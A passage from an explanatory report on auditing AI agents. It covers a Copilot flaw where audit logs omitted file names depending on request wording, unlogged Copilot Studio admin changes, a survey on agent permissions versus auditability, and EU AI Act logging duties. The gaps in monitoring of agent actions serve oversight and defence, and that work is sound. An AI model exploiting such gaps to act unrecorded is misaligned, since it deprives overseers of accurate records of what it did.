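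Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. The company reportedly did not notify customers or assign a CVE number, the standard public label for a security flaw. Korman published the account two days later. The fix helps with new events, but companies also needed to know that their older records might be incomplete, because anyone who had searched those records and concluded that nobody opened a certain file could have been wrong.

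Whether the log included the file name depended on how the user worded the request, which suggests that the log took file names from the links in Copilot's answer. A record from the storage system would not have had this weakness, because the storage system must identify a file to deliver it. The refund shop therefore has a good reason to turn on data events for its receipts bucket, even if the agent's own software already lists the files it reads.

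Datadog Security Labs later found a separate gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some administrative changes to agents produced no log event, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The shop can look for such gaps by performing a few known actions, such as reading a file, changing a setting and making a test refund, and then checking whether each one appears in the log.

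### How many companies can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organizations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

If 70% let AI act this way and 51% cannot audit everything, at least 21% of the sample, or about 230 organizations, must be in both groups. When asked a looser question, whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data, 84% said yes. At least 35% of the sample therefore claimed visibility but could not audit every action.

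The figures are the respondents' own estimates. "Every action" is a demanding standard, but some of the 49% may be overconfident, since AWS and Google leave reads of stored files out of their default logs. The security company Illumio probably sponsored the survey, since one of its vice presidents, Raghu Nandakumara, interprets the results in Zorz's article. Illumio sells products that limit what systems can reach, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents. Nandakumara says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

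### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers (which develop a system or sell it under their own name) and deployers (which use it in their work) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that put AI systems on the EU market (scope article, Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

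The Act has no special category for agents, so the duty depends on what an agent is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. An agent that refunds broken kettles would not normally fall under Annex III, but one that assesses whether the shop's customers are creditworthy enough to pay in installments probably would.

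These duties do not apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, as Slovenia's regulator AKOS confirms. For high-risk AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as elevators, the date is August 2, 2028.

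A company that deploys a hiring agent now may still be using it in December 2027. If it relies on the cloud logs for its record, it will have to set up longer storage before then, because AWS's 90-day history and Google's 30 days of Data Access logs both fall short of six months.
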